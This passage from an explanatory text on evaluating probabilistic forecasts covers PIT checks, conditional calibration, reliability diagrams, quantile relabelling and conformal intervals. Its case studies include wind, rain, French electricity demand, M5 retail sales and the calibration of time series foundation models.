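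Marginal calibration is a different property, which requires the average of the forecast distributions to equal the long-run distribution of the outcomes. To check it, the analyst averages the forecast probabilities that the outcome falls at or below a threshold, subtracts the share of outcomes that did, and plots the difference for every threshold. The outcomes in the simulation have a long-run variance of 2. The average forecast distribution has a variance of 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster and 2.4 for Hamill's forecaster, so both fail. The ideal and climatological forecasters pass.

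A forecaster can also be marginally calibrated without being probabilistically calibrated. For example, a forecaster who sees $\mu$ but reverses its sign issues $N(-\mu, 1)$. The mix of forecasts over the year is right, but they are issued on the wrong days. The error is clear in the PIT histogram, where 23% of values fall in the lowest twentieth of the range and 23% in the highest.

The climatological forecaster passes both checks and still has the worst scores of the four in the simulation. On a day when $\mu = 1$, its PIT value has a 9% chance of falling in the top twentieth and almost no chance of falling in the bottom one. Days with negative $\mu$ offset this, so the pooled PIT distribution is uniform. Wu and Griffin show that, for a single day, a forecaster's expected logarithmic score exceeds that of the true distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that day's PIT distribution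 and the uniform one. For the climatological forecaster, the pooled PIT distribution has a divergence of zero, but the daily divergence averages $\tfrac12\log 2 = 0.35$, which matches the gap of 0.34 in the simulation.

A uniform PIT is necessary but not sufficient for a correct forecast. A clear departure from uniformity in a large enough sample shows that the forecasts are wrong, but a flat histogram can come from forecasts that are ideal or from ones that are only right on average.

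In a 2011 reply to Gneiting and colleagues, the economists James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis argue that this example is unrealistic for time series and overstates the problem. They present an alternative in which existing methods can distinguish between the forecasters. In the original simulation, each day's $\mu$ is independent of the last, so the climatological forecaster's PIT values are independent as well as uniform, and past days give no information about the error. Mitchell and Wallis call forecasts completely calibrated when their PIT values are both uniform and independent.

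That works if the only relevant information is the series' own history and the tests can detect any kind of dependence. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts: A Comment*, points out that neither condition need hold. Forecasters often use other predictors, and independent, uniform PIT values don't show that they have used them well. He also constructs a series with no other predictors in which every outcome follows $N(0,1)$, but a scrambled function of the previous outcome gives the next one almost exactly. Standard PIT checks would find nothing wrong with a constant $N(0,1)$ forecast. If the function leaves a variance of only 0.01, a forecaster who knows the function can issue distributions a tenth as wide, with a CRPS a tenth as large.

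Tsyplakov admits that the series is artificial, but the cases in random order show that ordinary data can hide errors in the same way. Comparing average scores reveals the difference in both examples, provided someone has produced the better forecast. Without one, the analyst can still check subsets of the cases for errors that cancel out overall. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) notes that forecasts whose PIT values are uniform overall may still be miscalibrated in the region a user cares about.

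## Finding and repairing errors that cancel out on average

The pooled mixture forecaster passes the overall coverage and PIT checks, so an analyst has to look at the volatile cases separately to find its error. Conditional calibration means that calibration holds within groups of cases as well as over all of them. The analyst can group cases by their predictors or by the forecasts themselves.

### Grouping by predictors

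*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient an interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The intervals are right for 95% of patients, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. If under-25s make up 4% of patients, the overall figure is still 95% when the intervals are right for 99% of everyone else.

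Separate PIT histograms for each group can reveal errors that cancel out on average. For the mixture forecaster, about 10% of PIT values in volatile cases fall below 0.05 and about 10% above 0.95, while calm cases have almost none in either range.

The groups must depend only on what the forecaster knew before the outcome, for the same reason that evaluators shouldn't score only the extreme outcomes. The analyst should also choose the groups in advance, because with enough groups even a perfect forecaster will fail a test by chance. Small groups reveal only large errors. Over 50 cases, for example, the observed coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

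### Grouping by the forecast

Evaluators often have only the forecasts and the outcomes. They can still group cases in which the forecaster said similar things. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, set out several versions, including these three:

- **Threshold calibration**, $P(Y \le t \mid F(t)) = F(t)$ for every $t$. On the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance that demand will be at most 80, it should be at most 80 on 30% of them.
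- **Quantile calibration**. Among cases with the same predicted $q$-quantile, a share $q$ of outcomes should fall at or below it, for every $q$.
- **Auto-calibration**, $P(Y \le y \mid F) = F(y)$ for every $y$. Among cases with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes should follow that distribution.

All three are stricter than requiring a flat PIT histogram. Suppose a shop's demand is low (0 to 50), medium (50 to 100) or high (100 to 150), and is spread evenly within each range. A forecaster issues three different forecasts equally often.

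| Forecast | Stated chance of low, medium, high | True chance of low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Gneiting and Resin designed these numbers so that the PIT values are exactly uniform and the average forecast matches the long-run distribution of outcomes. A threshold check at 75 shows the errors. Forecast A gives a 62.5% chance that demand will be at most 75, but the true chance is 55%. Forecast C gives 37.5%, but the true chance is 45%.

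If the forecast cumulative distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing over a shared range, quantile calibration guarantees uniform PIT values. If the forecaster also chooses from a countable list of distributions, threshold and quantile calibration are equivalent. Auto-calibration implies both, but a forecaster can pass every threshold and quantile check without being auto-calibrated. Auto-calibration is the hardest to check because forecasters seldom issue the same distribution twice, whereas threshold and quantile checks only need cases with a similar forecast probability or quantile.

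The unfocused forecaster, who adds a random error to half of each forecast distribution, also has uniform PIT values. The outcome falls below its predicted median 65% of the time when that median is 2, and 35% of the time when it is −2. A very high median is more likely to contain an upward error than a downward one, and the reverse holds for a very low median, so the forecasts are too extreme in both directions.

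Grouping by forecast doesn't reveal that a forecaster is missing information. The pooled mixture forecaster issues the same distribution every time and the outcomes follow it, so it passes all three checks. Finding its error requires the calm and volatile labels.

Gneiting and Resin point out that even an auto-calibrated forecast can fail a check that compares stated variances with the variance of outcomes. The ideal forecaster in the weather thought experiment always states a variance of 1, but the outcomes have a variance of 2 because the mean changes from day to day. Comparing stated variances with squared errors around the predicted mean avoids the problem.

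### Reliability diagrams

Reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequencies against stated probabilities, can show threshold calibration directly. For a quantile, the diagram plots the actual quantile of the outcomes that followed similar predictions against the predicted value. Calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal.

Since nearly every stated probability is unique, the analyst has to pool neighbouring cases. Gneiting and Resin extend the method of Dimitriadis and colleagues, which uses isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases, assuming that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often as those with lower ones. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this curve by sorting the cases by stated probability and merging neighbours whenever the observed frequency drops.

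| Stated probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened (1) or not (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted frequency | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The second case has a frequency of 1 and the third has 0, so the algorithm merges them into a group with frequency 1/2. That is still above the fourth case's 0, so it adds the fourth case to the group, which lowers the frequency to 1/3. The frequencies no longer decrease anywhere, so the algorithm stops. No non-decreasing curve has a lower average Brier score on these cases.

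Six cases provide little evidence about the forecaster, so the analyst should add a tolerance band. A long flat stretch in a large sample suggests that differences between the stated probabilities were uninformative.

Gneiting and Resin advise checking the PIT values and the average forecast first. If either check fails badly, the conditional versions of these checks must fail too. If both pass, the analyst can go on to reliability diagrams at the thresholds and quantiles that matter.

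They apply this to the Bank of England's quarterly inflation forecasts since 2004. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the diagrams for the 2% inflation target and the 75% quantile showed only minor deviations. At four or more quarters ahead, the forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast taken from the long-run distribution of inflation.

### Two studies of time series foundation models

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) applies conditional checks to 14 pre-trained models. It uses 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, and none of the models had any further training on them. The study measures calibration error at the nine quantile levels from 10% to 90% in three ways:

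- **Pooled error** compares each level with the share of outcomes at or below that predicted quantile, over all cases and all forecast steps together.
- **Per-horizon error** makes the same comparison separately for each forecast step and then averages the gaps.
- **Quantile-conditioned error** uses isotonic regression at each step to estimate how this share changes with the predicted value, and averages the distances from the stated level.

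Each measure is at least as large as the one before it, because the earlier one averages signed errors that can cancel. If the 90% quantile covers 95% of outcomes one day ahead and 85% a week ahead, the pooled error is zero and the per-horizon error is 5 percentage points.

| Model | Pooled error (points) | Per-horizon error | Quantile-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
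| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| Average of all 14 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 13.1 |

The per-horizon error was 40% larger than the pooled error on average, and the quantile-conditioned error was nearly twice the pooled error. Part of the increase is noise. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a per-horizon error of about 3.4 points if tested on 100 independent cases, and isotonic regression finds some pattern even in random data. To estimate the effect of chance, the study shuffled the records of hits and misses between series and recomputed the errors. Chance accounted for roughly half of the 3.5-point increase from per-horizon to quantile-conditioned error. Of the 686 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a test, 82% had a significant gap between pooled and per-horizon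 error, and 65% had a significant gap between per-horizon and quantile-conditioned error.

The errors in Moirai-Small's hourly pollution forecasts mostly cancelled out, so its pooled error was only 1.5 points. But when the model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, compared with about 2% when its predictions were lowest. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion in Seattle, its speed forecasts were too low, and 29% of actual speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. Both models' forecasts were too extreme, like those of the unfocused forecaster.

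Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Beyond Accuracy*. They compared five foundation models with two baselines, the classical statistical method ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, on six datasets covering product reviews, shopping, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. The foundation models were generally better calibrated than the baselines, with errors close to or below 5 points on every dataset except patents, where every method did badly. The baselines' intervals were consistently too wide, while the foundation models' intervals were not generally too wide or too narrow.

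The two studies are compatible. Adler and colleagues measured pooled error, and the 2026 study's pooled errors for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, which both studies tested, are also about 5 points. The additional errors appear only when the forecast steps or the predicted values are analysed separately. Errors of opposite sign would also produce no general tendency towards wide or narrow intervals. "Better than ARIMA" compares methods, while the 2026 study had no baselines and measured the distance from perfect calibration. The 2026 study also included its two worst performers, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, which Adler and colleagues did not test.

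Adler and colleagues also replaced the output layers of their models. Models that output quantiles, a Student's $t$ or a mixture were about equally well calibrated, but those that output a normal distribution were worse and gave intervals that were too wide. For long forecasts, models that fed their own predictions back in as data became overconfident, especially when they predicted only a few steps at a time.

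### Relabelling quantiles

If a forecaster's 97% quantile has in the past exceeded only 90% of outcomes, it can serve as the 90% quantile from now on. This is called quantile relabelling, and it needs no change to the model:

1. Collect past forecasts and outcomes that played no part in the fitting, and compute their PIT values.
2. For each level $u$, compute $R(u)$, the share of PIT values at or below $u$.
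3. To issue a corrected $q$-quantile, find the level $u$ at which $R(u) = q$, and issue the original forecast's $u$-quantile.

In terms of probabilities, the corrected cumulative distribution is $R(F(y))$.

Suppose a shop has 20 past PIT values: 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72, 0.80, 0.86, 0.91, 0.94, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Only ten lie strictly between 0.10 and 0.90, so the shop's 80% intervals covered 50% of outcomes. The next forecast is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30.

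| Quantile wanted | Level to use | Original quantile | Corrected quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 (2nd smallest PIT value) | 62 | 38 |
| 50% | 0.48 (10th) | 100 | 98 |
| 90% | 0.97 (18th) | 138 | 156 |

The corrected 80% interval runs from 38 to 156. Intervals made this way would have covered 16 of the 20 past outcomes, or 80%.

Coverage will be slightly lower for a new outcome. If the PIT values are exchangeable, the chance that the next one is at or below the 18th smallest of 20 is $18/21$, or 86%. Using the 19th, which is 0.98, raises that chance to $19/21$, or 90%, and raises the corrected 90% quantile to 162. Twenty values are too few for a corrected 99% quantile.

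Isotonic regression, a common way to estimate $R$, fits a non-decreasing curve through the stated levels and their observed frequencies. Platt scaling instead fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. In the November 2026 study, these and two other methods performed similarly because they all estimate the same observed frequencies at the fitted levels.

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling differed at levels outside the fitted range. When the study fitted the maps only on the 10% to 90% levels, the average error at the 1% quantile was 10.3 points for isotonic regression, 3.9 for Platt scaling and 7.7 with no correction. When it also fitted the extreme levels, isotonic regression was best, with an error of 1.9 points at the 1% quantile. Forecasters who need extreme quantiles should therefore include them in the fit, or use a smooth curve if they can't.

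### What a single map leaves behind

Relabelling the constant-variance forecaster for the calm and volatile cases replaces its $N(0, 5)$ forecast with the pooled mixture. This corrects overall coverage, but coverage of volatile cases is still only 80% because every case gets the same correction.

The same happens when errors differ between forecast steps. In the example above, the 90% quantile covered 95% of outcomes one day ahead and 85% a week ahead. A single map must use the same replacement level for both. A higher level raises the coverage of both, which can help the week-ahead forecasts but not the day-ahead ones, and a lower level does the opposite. One of the two errors is therefore always at least 5 points, so their average can't go below 2.5. The study proves that, in general, no single map can reduce the per-horizon error below half the gap between per-horizon and pooled error.

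It also proves that removing the pooled error with a map can increase the quantile-conditioned error. In the proof, two kinds of case have the same predicted median, so the check groups them together and their opposite errors cancel. After relabelling, their predicted medians differ, so the check groups them separately and the errors no longer cancel.

The study tested relabelling on the 42 dataset configurations with at least 50 forecast windows. It fitted the maps on the earliest 20% of each series' windows and tested them on the later ones. Where each series had only one window, it fitted the maps on a random subset of the series instead. Isotonic regression cut the pooled error by 37%, the per-horizon error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%.

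Relabelling helped most when a model's errors were similar across cases. It removed 51% to 62% of the pooled error for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, but 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. For Chronos-2's forecasts of daily traffic in Seattle, it raised the coverage of 90% intervals from 77% to 91%, but it left the pattern in Moirai-Small's pollution forecasts almost unchanged.

One remedy is to fit a separate recalibration map for each group or forecast step, but this leaves less data for each map. With 1,000 independent cases, the observed frequency at the 90% level has a standard error of about 1 point. Splitting the cases into 20 groups of 50 raises the standard error to 4.2 points in each group. Separate maps are therefore worthwhile only if the groups' errors differ by more than that.

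When the error depends on the predicted value, the forecaster can correct it with the quantile reliability diagram. If outcomes that follow a predicted 10% quantile of 80 have an actual 10% quantile of 65, the forecaster issues 65 instead. Because the correction varies with the forecast, it can pull extreme predictions back towards the centre. It needs a separate curve for each quantile level, and the corrected quantiles may need sorting into increasing order.

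### Conformal intervals

Conformal methods can also repair a model's intervals. Barber and colleagues describe the split version, which sets aside part of the data. With an estimate of the spread, it works as follows for a 90% interval:

1. Use one part of the data to fit a predicted centre $\hat\mu(x)$ and a predicted spread $\hat\sigma(x)$.
2. For each of the $n$ cases set aside, compute the scaled error $r_i = |y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)|/\hat\sigma(x_i)$.
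3. Take the $k$-th smallest scaled error, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$ rounded up, and call it $r^*$.
4. For a new case, issue the interval $\hat\mu(x) \pm r^*\,\hat\sigma(x)$.

If the cases are exchangeable, the rank argument guarantees at least 90% coverage overall, however poor $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are. Setting $\hat\sigma$ to 1 for every case gives the basic method, in which all intervals have the same width. The quality of $\hat\sigma$ determines how coverage is distributed across cases, as the calm and volatile cases show.

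| Predicted spread, calm and volatile | Interval, calm | Interval, volatile | Coverage, calm | Coverage, volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | ±3.85 | ±3.85 | 99.99% | 80% |
| 1 and 2 | ±2.09 | ±4.18 | 96% | 84% |
| 1 and 3 (correct) | ±1.64 | ±4.93 | 90% | 90% |

Overall coverage is 90% in every row. Halving the predicted spreads from 1 and 3 to 0.5 and 1.5 would double $r^*$ and leave the intervals unchanged. The ranking therefore corrects a scaling error shared by all cases, but not a wrong ratio between their predicted spreads.

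A forecaster who starts from predicted quantiles can do something similar. For each past case, the forecaster records how far the outcome fell outside the predicted interval, using a negative number if it fell inside. The forecaster then moves both endpoints outwards by the ranked value, or inwards if it is negative. The adjusted intervals keep the asymmetry and changing width of the original forecast.

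### Guarantees for groups and for single cases

The forecaster can also guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance, by ranking only the past errors from the new case's own group. Each group needs at least 9 past errors for a finite 90% interval, 19 for a 95% interval, and 99 for a 99% interval. If groups overlap, as "under 25" and "smoker" do, Barber and colleagues compute a width for each group the new case belongs to and use the largest.

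Doctors and patients would prefer a guarantee for each individual, but a useful one is impossible without assumptions about the data. If a predictor such as blood pressure varies continuously, no past patient has exactly the new patient's value, and outcomes at that value could be completely different from those nearby. An interval whose guarantee must hold for every possible data distribution therefore has to be infinitely long on average. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved versions of this result. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the limit as a choice between giving up the guarantee and issuing trivial prediction sets.

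Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every possible group that contains at least 10% of patients. Issuing 99.5% intervals to everyone satisfies it, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. For normal errors, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. They prove that no method can meet the requirement with intervals essentially shorter than these.

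The limit applies to guarantees that hold without assumptions about the data. If outcomes change smoothly with the predictors, methods that learn from nearby cases can approach the right coverage for each individual as the data grow. A good model of the spread can also give accurate coverage for each case, as in the last row of the table, but the forecaster has no guarantee that the model is right.

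### When the future differs from the past

All these repairs assume that future errors will resemble past ones. In the November 2026 study, isotonic regression cut the pooled error by 67% when the fitting windows were a random sample from the whole period, but by 37% when they came from the past. A random split mixes past and future, so the fitting data resemble the test data more closely. Forecasters can't fit a repair on future data, so they should judge it by fitting it on earlier data and testing it on later data.

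A common response to drift is to refit the correction on a moving window, as in ensemble model output statistics.

Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the target after every outcome. Let $a_t$ be the miss rate that the forecaster aims for at step $t$, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise. For 90% coverage, the update is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - m_t),$$

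where $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\gamma = 0.02$, a miss lowers the target miss rate from 10% to 8.2%, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it to 10.2%. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the target stays level only if 10% of outcomes fall outside. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T m_t = 0.1 + \frac{a_1 - a_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The forecaster issues an unlimited interval when $a_t$ reaches 0 and an empty one when it reaches 1, so $a_t$ stays within a fixed range. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero, and the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if the data drift.

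This guarantee is again about an average, so the intervals can be too narrow at the start of a volatile period and too wide after it. *Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling* reports that several foundation models covered too few outcomes in volatile periods, even though their overall coverage was nearly correct. Across four datasets, a GARCH model of the forecast errors gave markedly better conditional calibration than adaptive conformal prediction. One likely reason is that a GARCH model uses the size of every error, while the update above uses only whether the outcome fell outside the interval.

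### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Forecasters often combine several predictive distributions by averaging their probabilities, a method called the linear pool. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) shows that averaging tends to make forecasts more spread out, so averaging different calibrated forecasts produces an uncalibrated one.

Suppose a shop's demand is the sum of online and in-store sales, which are independent and normal, each with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. One forecaster knows the online sales and the other knows the in-store sales. Each forecasts demand as a normal distribution with a mean of the known sales plus 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so both are calibrated.

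The first forecaster's PIT value depends only on in-store sales, and the second's only on online sales, so the two values are independent and uniform. The PIT value of the averaged forecast is the average of the two. This average is usually near the middle, so its histogram is a triangle with its peak at 0.5. The pooled 50% interval covers 75% of outcomes, and the pooled 90% interval covers 99%.

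The same reasoning works for any set of calibrated continuous forecasts. If the weights are $w_i$, the pooled forecast's PIT value is $\sum_i w_i F_i(Y)$, a weighted average of uniform numbers. Each uniform number has variance $1/12$, and their weighted average has a smaller variance unless they are always equal. The pooled PIT value therefore can't be uniform when the forecasts differ.

This widening is useful when the individual forecasts are overconfident, which helps explain why linear pools often do well.

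If the individual forecasts are already calibrated, the pooled one needs correcting. Gneiting and Ranjan recommend the beta-transformed linear pool, which for two forecasts is

$$G(y) = B_{a,b}\big(w F_1(y) + (1-w) F_2(y)\big).$$

Here $B_{a,b}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, and the forecaster estimates $a$, $b$ and the weight $w$ from past forecasts and outcomes. The beta transformation is quantile relabelling with a smooth two-parameter map. In the shop example, the exact correction would use the pooled forecast's 16% and 84% quantiles as the ends of the 90% interval.

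The shop has to recalibrate after averaging, because if it recalibrates each forecaster separately and then averages them, the pooled intervals will be too wide again. Sharing the underlying information would be far better than combining the forecasts, since someone who could see both sales figures would know total demand exactly. Gneiting and Ranjan note that sharing is rarely possible, because the data may be too extensive or confidential, or because experts can't fully explain the basis for their opinions.

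## Measured gains in weather, energy and retail forecasting

To measure the benefit of varying the spread from case to case, a study should compare two sets of forecasts with the same centres and vary the spread in only one of them. Few published comparisons do this, because a new method usually changes the centres too. If a better model shrinks every error by 5% and the forecaster narrows every distribution by 5% to match, the CRPS also falls by 5%, even if the spread doesn't vary from case to case.

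### Wind speed at Stateline

The wind speed comparison by Gneiting and colleagues covers every hour from May to November 2003 at the Stateline wind farm, forecast two hours ahead. It has three methods:

- Persistence takes the latest observed speed as its centre and builds the distribution from the last 19 errors of that rule.
- The autoregressive method predicts from recent speeds and the daily cycle, with a normal distribution. Its spread changes only slowly, as a 40-day training window moves forward.
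- The regime-switching method also uses two weather towers elsewhere in the region. It identifies the current wind regime and fits a separate model for each, with a spread that depends on conditions.

| Method | Mean absolute error (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.61 | 1.20 | 89.2% | 7.51 |
| Autoregressive | 1.53 | 1.12 | 90.4% | 6.55 |
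| Regime-switching | 1.34 | 0.97 | 88.4% | 5.31 |

The regime-switching method had a lower CRPS than the autoregressive one in all seven months. Over the whole period, its CRPS was 13% lower and its 90% intervals were 19% narrower, though they contained slightly less than 90% of the observed values.

Most of this gain came from better-centred forecasts, since the mean absolute error fell by 12%. The autoregressive method's CRPS was 0.73 times its mean absolute error. At the same ratio, the regime-switching method would have scored 0.98, and it scored 0.97. Its better spread and shape can therefore account for at most 0.01 of the gain, which is no larger than the rounding in the table.

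The spread at Stateline varied predictably. The squared deviations of the autoregressive method's PIT values were correlated up to five hours apart, and an earlier study by the same group improved the method by letting its variance change.

### Rain in the Alps

In *Distributional Regression Forests for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasting in Complex Terrain*, Schlosser, Hothorn and colleagues (2019) forecast daily July rain at 95 stations in and around Tyrol. They trained their models on data from 1985–2008, with 80 predictors from an 11-member weather ensemble, and tested them on 2009–2012. All the models used a normal distribution censored at zero, which gives the chance of a dry day by moving all the probability below zero to exactly zero.

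Their new method is the distributional forest. An ordinary regression tree splits the data wherever the mean differs between the two sides. A distributional tree can also split where the spread differs:

1. Fit one distribution to all the cases by maximum likelihood.
2. For each case, compute the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each parameter. This shows whether the case favours a higher or lower value of that parameter.
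3. Find the predictor most strongly associated with these derivatives, and split the cases on it.
4. Repeat within each part until the parts are too small to split.

In the calm-and-volatile example, both groups have mean 0, so an ordinary tree gains nothing by separating them. At the pooled fit, which has a variance of 5, the derivative with respect to the standard deviation averages −0.36 for calm cases and +0.36 for volatile ones, so a distributional tree separates them immediately.

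A forest consists of 100 such trees, each grown on a random subset of the data. To forecast a new case, it gives each past case a weight that depends on how often the two end up in the same part of a tree, then fits the distribution to the weighted cases.

The comparison included a forest model, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) and two GAMLSS models, one with predictors chosen using meteorological knowledge and the other with predictors selected by boosting. In repeated cross-validation at Axams, a station in the middle of the region, the GAMLSS models had a CRPS about 4% lower than that of EMOS, and the forest model's was about 5.5% lower. All four models looked adequately calibrated in residual plots.

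Across all 95 stations, the forest performed slightly better than both GAMLSS models, but EMOS was best at a few stations in the north-east. Four Julys contain only 124 days, so some of these local results are probably due to chance. Several differences shrank under cross-validation.

EMOS already varies its spread with the ensemble's, so the 4% to 5.5% gain comes from using more predictors and more flexible formulas for both the centre and the spread. The study did not include a constant-spread forecast, so it cannot show how much varying the spread helps.

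More elaborate distributions added little. Schlosser and colleagues refitted the models at 15 stations with a heavier-tailed distribution and with a two-part model that treats dry days separately. The two-part model helped slightly at some stations, but its results varied more from one station to another.

They also cite simulations suggesting that forests using these derivatives clearly beat forests that split on the mean when only the variance changes with the predictors. If the spread rises and falls with the mean, the two do about equally well, because a split on the mean also separates the spreads.

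### Electricity demand in France

*Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison, using day-ahead forecasts of French national electricity demand. The base model is a regression whose coefficients drift over time, with normal errors of nearly constant variance. A second version keeps the same point forecast but lets the standard deviation depend on the season, holidays, temperature, cloud cover and the forecast demand.

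Both versions looked well calibrated. Varying the spread cut the CRPS from 285 to 281 megawatts, a gain of 1.2% before rounding. The quantile loss fell by 14% at the 1% level and by 11% at the 99% level. (The CRPS values look too small. The point forecast had a root mean squared error of 1,000 to 1,120 megawatts, which implies a CRPS near 600. The reported figure is probably the average quantile loss, which is half the CRPS, and the percentage is the same either way.)

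The two results differ so much because the CRPS gives the tails little weight. For a correct normal forecast, the quantile levels below 5% and above 95% make up a tenth of all levels but contribute only 2% of the expected CRPS.

A hypothetical example gives gains of about the same size. Suppose errors are normally distributed, with one standard deviation on half the days and a different one on the rest. One forecaster knows which days are which, and the other always uses the overall standard deviation.

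| Standard deviations on the two kinds of day | Cut in CRPS | Cut in loss at the 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.25% | 3% |
| 0.78 and 1.22 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 7% | 31% |

A CRPS gain of 1.2% is therefore what one would expect if the spread of demand errors typically varies by about a fifth around its average. Anyone who acts on the median gains nothing, because the two versions have the same median, but a grid operator who sets reserves from the 1% and 99% quantiles gets the full 11% to 14% gain.

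De Vilmarest and colleagues then averaged three demand forecasts, each based on a different weather forecast. This improved the centre of the predicted distribution. In 2024, a plain average lowered the root mean squared error from 1,000 megawatts for the best single source to 957. With the centre fixed at a weighted average, modelling the spread cut the loss by about 6% at the 1% quantile and 2% at the 99% quantile. When they also let the spread grow with the disagreement between the three demand forecasts, the cut was about 9% at both quantiles.

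Two further versions added information about the three models' standard deviations, but they described the tails no better. Those standard deviations barely change over time, so they are little help in identifying risky days.

For electricity prices, the evidence from Cataldo's neural networks, described earlier, concerns the centre.

### Retail sales with many zeros

Entrants in the M5 competition forecast daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, a total of 30,490 series. One of its two tracks required nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, shows that nearly every series has a variance larger than its mean, so a single Poisson distribution fits badly and predicts far too few days without sales. A negative binomial distribution accounts for most of the days without sales that the Poisson misses.

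Ziel then tested seven count distributions on one-day-ahead forecasts. Every parameter had its own linear formula, with about 100 coefficients for past sales, weekday, product and store. The benchmark was ARIMA, a classical time series method.

| Distribution | Parameters | Average quantile loss | Change from ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA benchmark | – | 0.2299 | – |
| Poisson | 1 | 0.2112 | −8.1% |
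| Geometric | 1 | 0.2233 | −2.9% |
| Negative binomial | 2 | 0.2105 | −8.4% |
| Generalized Poisson | 2 | 0.2116 | −7.9% |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 2 | 0.2220 | −3.4% |
| Waring | 2 | 0.2386 | +3.8% |
| Double Poisson | 2 | 0.2388 | +3.9% |
| Best for each product group | 1 or 2 | 0.2058 | −10.5% |

Adding a second parameter alone barely improved the forecasts. The negative binomial beat the Poisson by 0.3%, and the other four two-parameter distributions did worse than the Poisson. The zero-inflated version was 5% worse, even though it seems well suited to data with so many zeros.

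Much of the excess variance in retail sales, relative to a Poisson distribution, comes from pooling days with different means. If a product's sales are Poisson with mean 1 on weekdays and mean 3 at weekends, their variance over the whole year is about 1.5 times their mean, even though each day's sales are Poisson. A formula for the mean that includes the day of the week removes this excess without a second distribution parameter. Ziel's selection criterion preferred the zero-inflated distribution for only about 6% of products.

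The quantile loss also distinguishes poorly between forecasts of small counts, because quantiles of sales are whole numbers. For a product that sells one unit a day on average, a Poisson and a negative binomial with variance 1.5 have the same quantiles at seven of the nine levels. They differ only at 97.5%, where the quantiles are 3 and 4, and at 99.5%, where they are 4 and 6.

A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the bad results, since Ziel fitted the models to groups of similar products over two years, and a typical group had about 200,000 daily records. He points to two weaknesses of models for the scale parameter. They are fitted to the errors around the estimated mean, so any mistake in the mean carries over to the scale. With a logarithmic link, a moderately high prediction on the log scale can also become an enormous parameter value.

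The last row of the table suggests that no single distribution suits all products. The Waring distribution was best on the selection criterion for 32% of the groups, yet its average loss was worse than ARIMA's, so it must have performed badly on others. Picking the best distribution for each group lowered the loss by 2.6% compared with the Poisson. The resulting loss was close to that of the best competition entries, which beat ARIMA by about 12% on these series.

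### Scoring an ensemble of limited size

Weather forecasters usually issue ensembles, and since 2024 several groups have trained neural networks to produce them by minimizing the CRPS directly, which requires a small change to the score. The standard CRPS of an ensemble with $M$ members subtracts half the average distance between two members, and that average includes each member's zero distance from itself. If the members are independent draws from a distribution $F$, these zeros shrink the expected average to $(M-1)/M$ of its value for $F$. An ensemble drawn from the true distribution therefore has an expected score $1 + 1/M$ times that of the distribution itself, which is 2% worse with 50 members and 50% worse with two.

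The fair CRPS corrects this by averaging only over pairs of different members. For members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and outcome $y$, it is

$$\frac1M\sum_j |x_j - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}|x_j - x_k| .$$

Its expected value equals the CRPS of $F$ for any ensemble size from two upwards.

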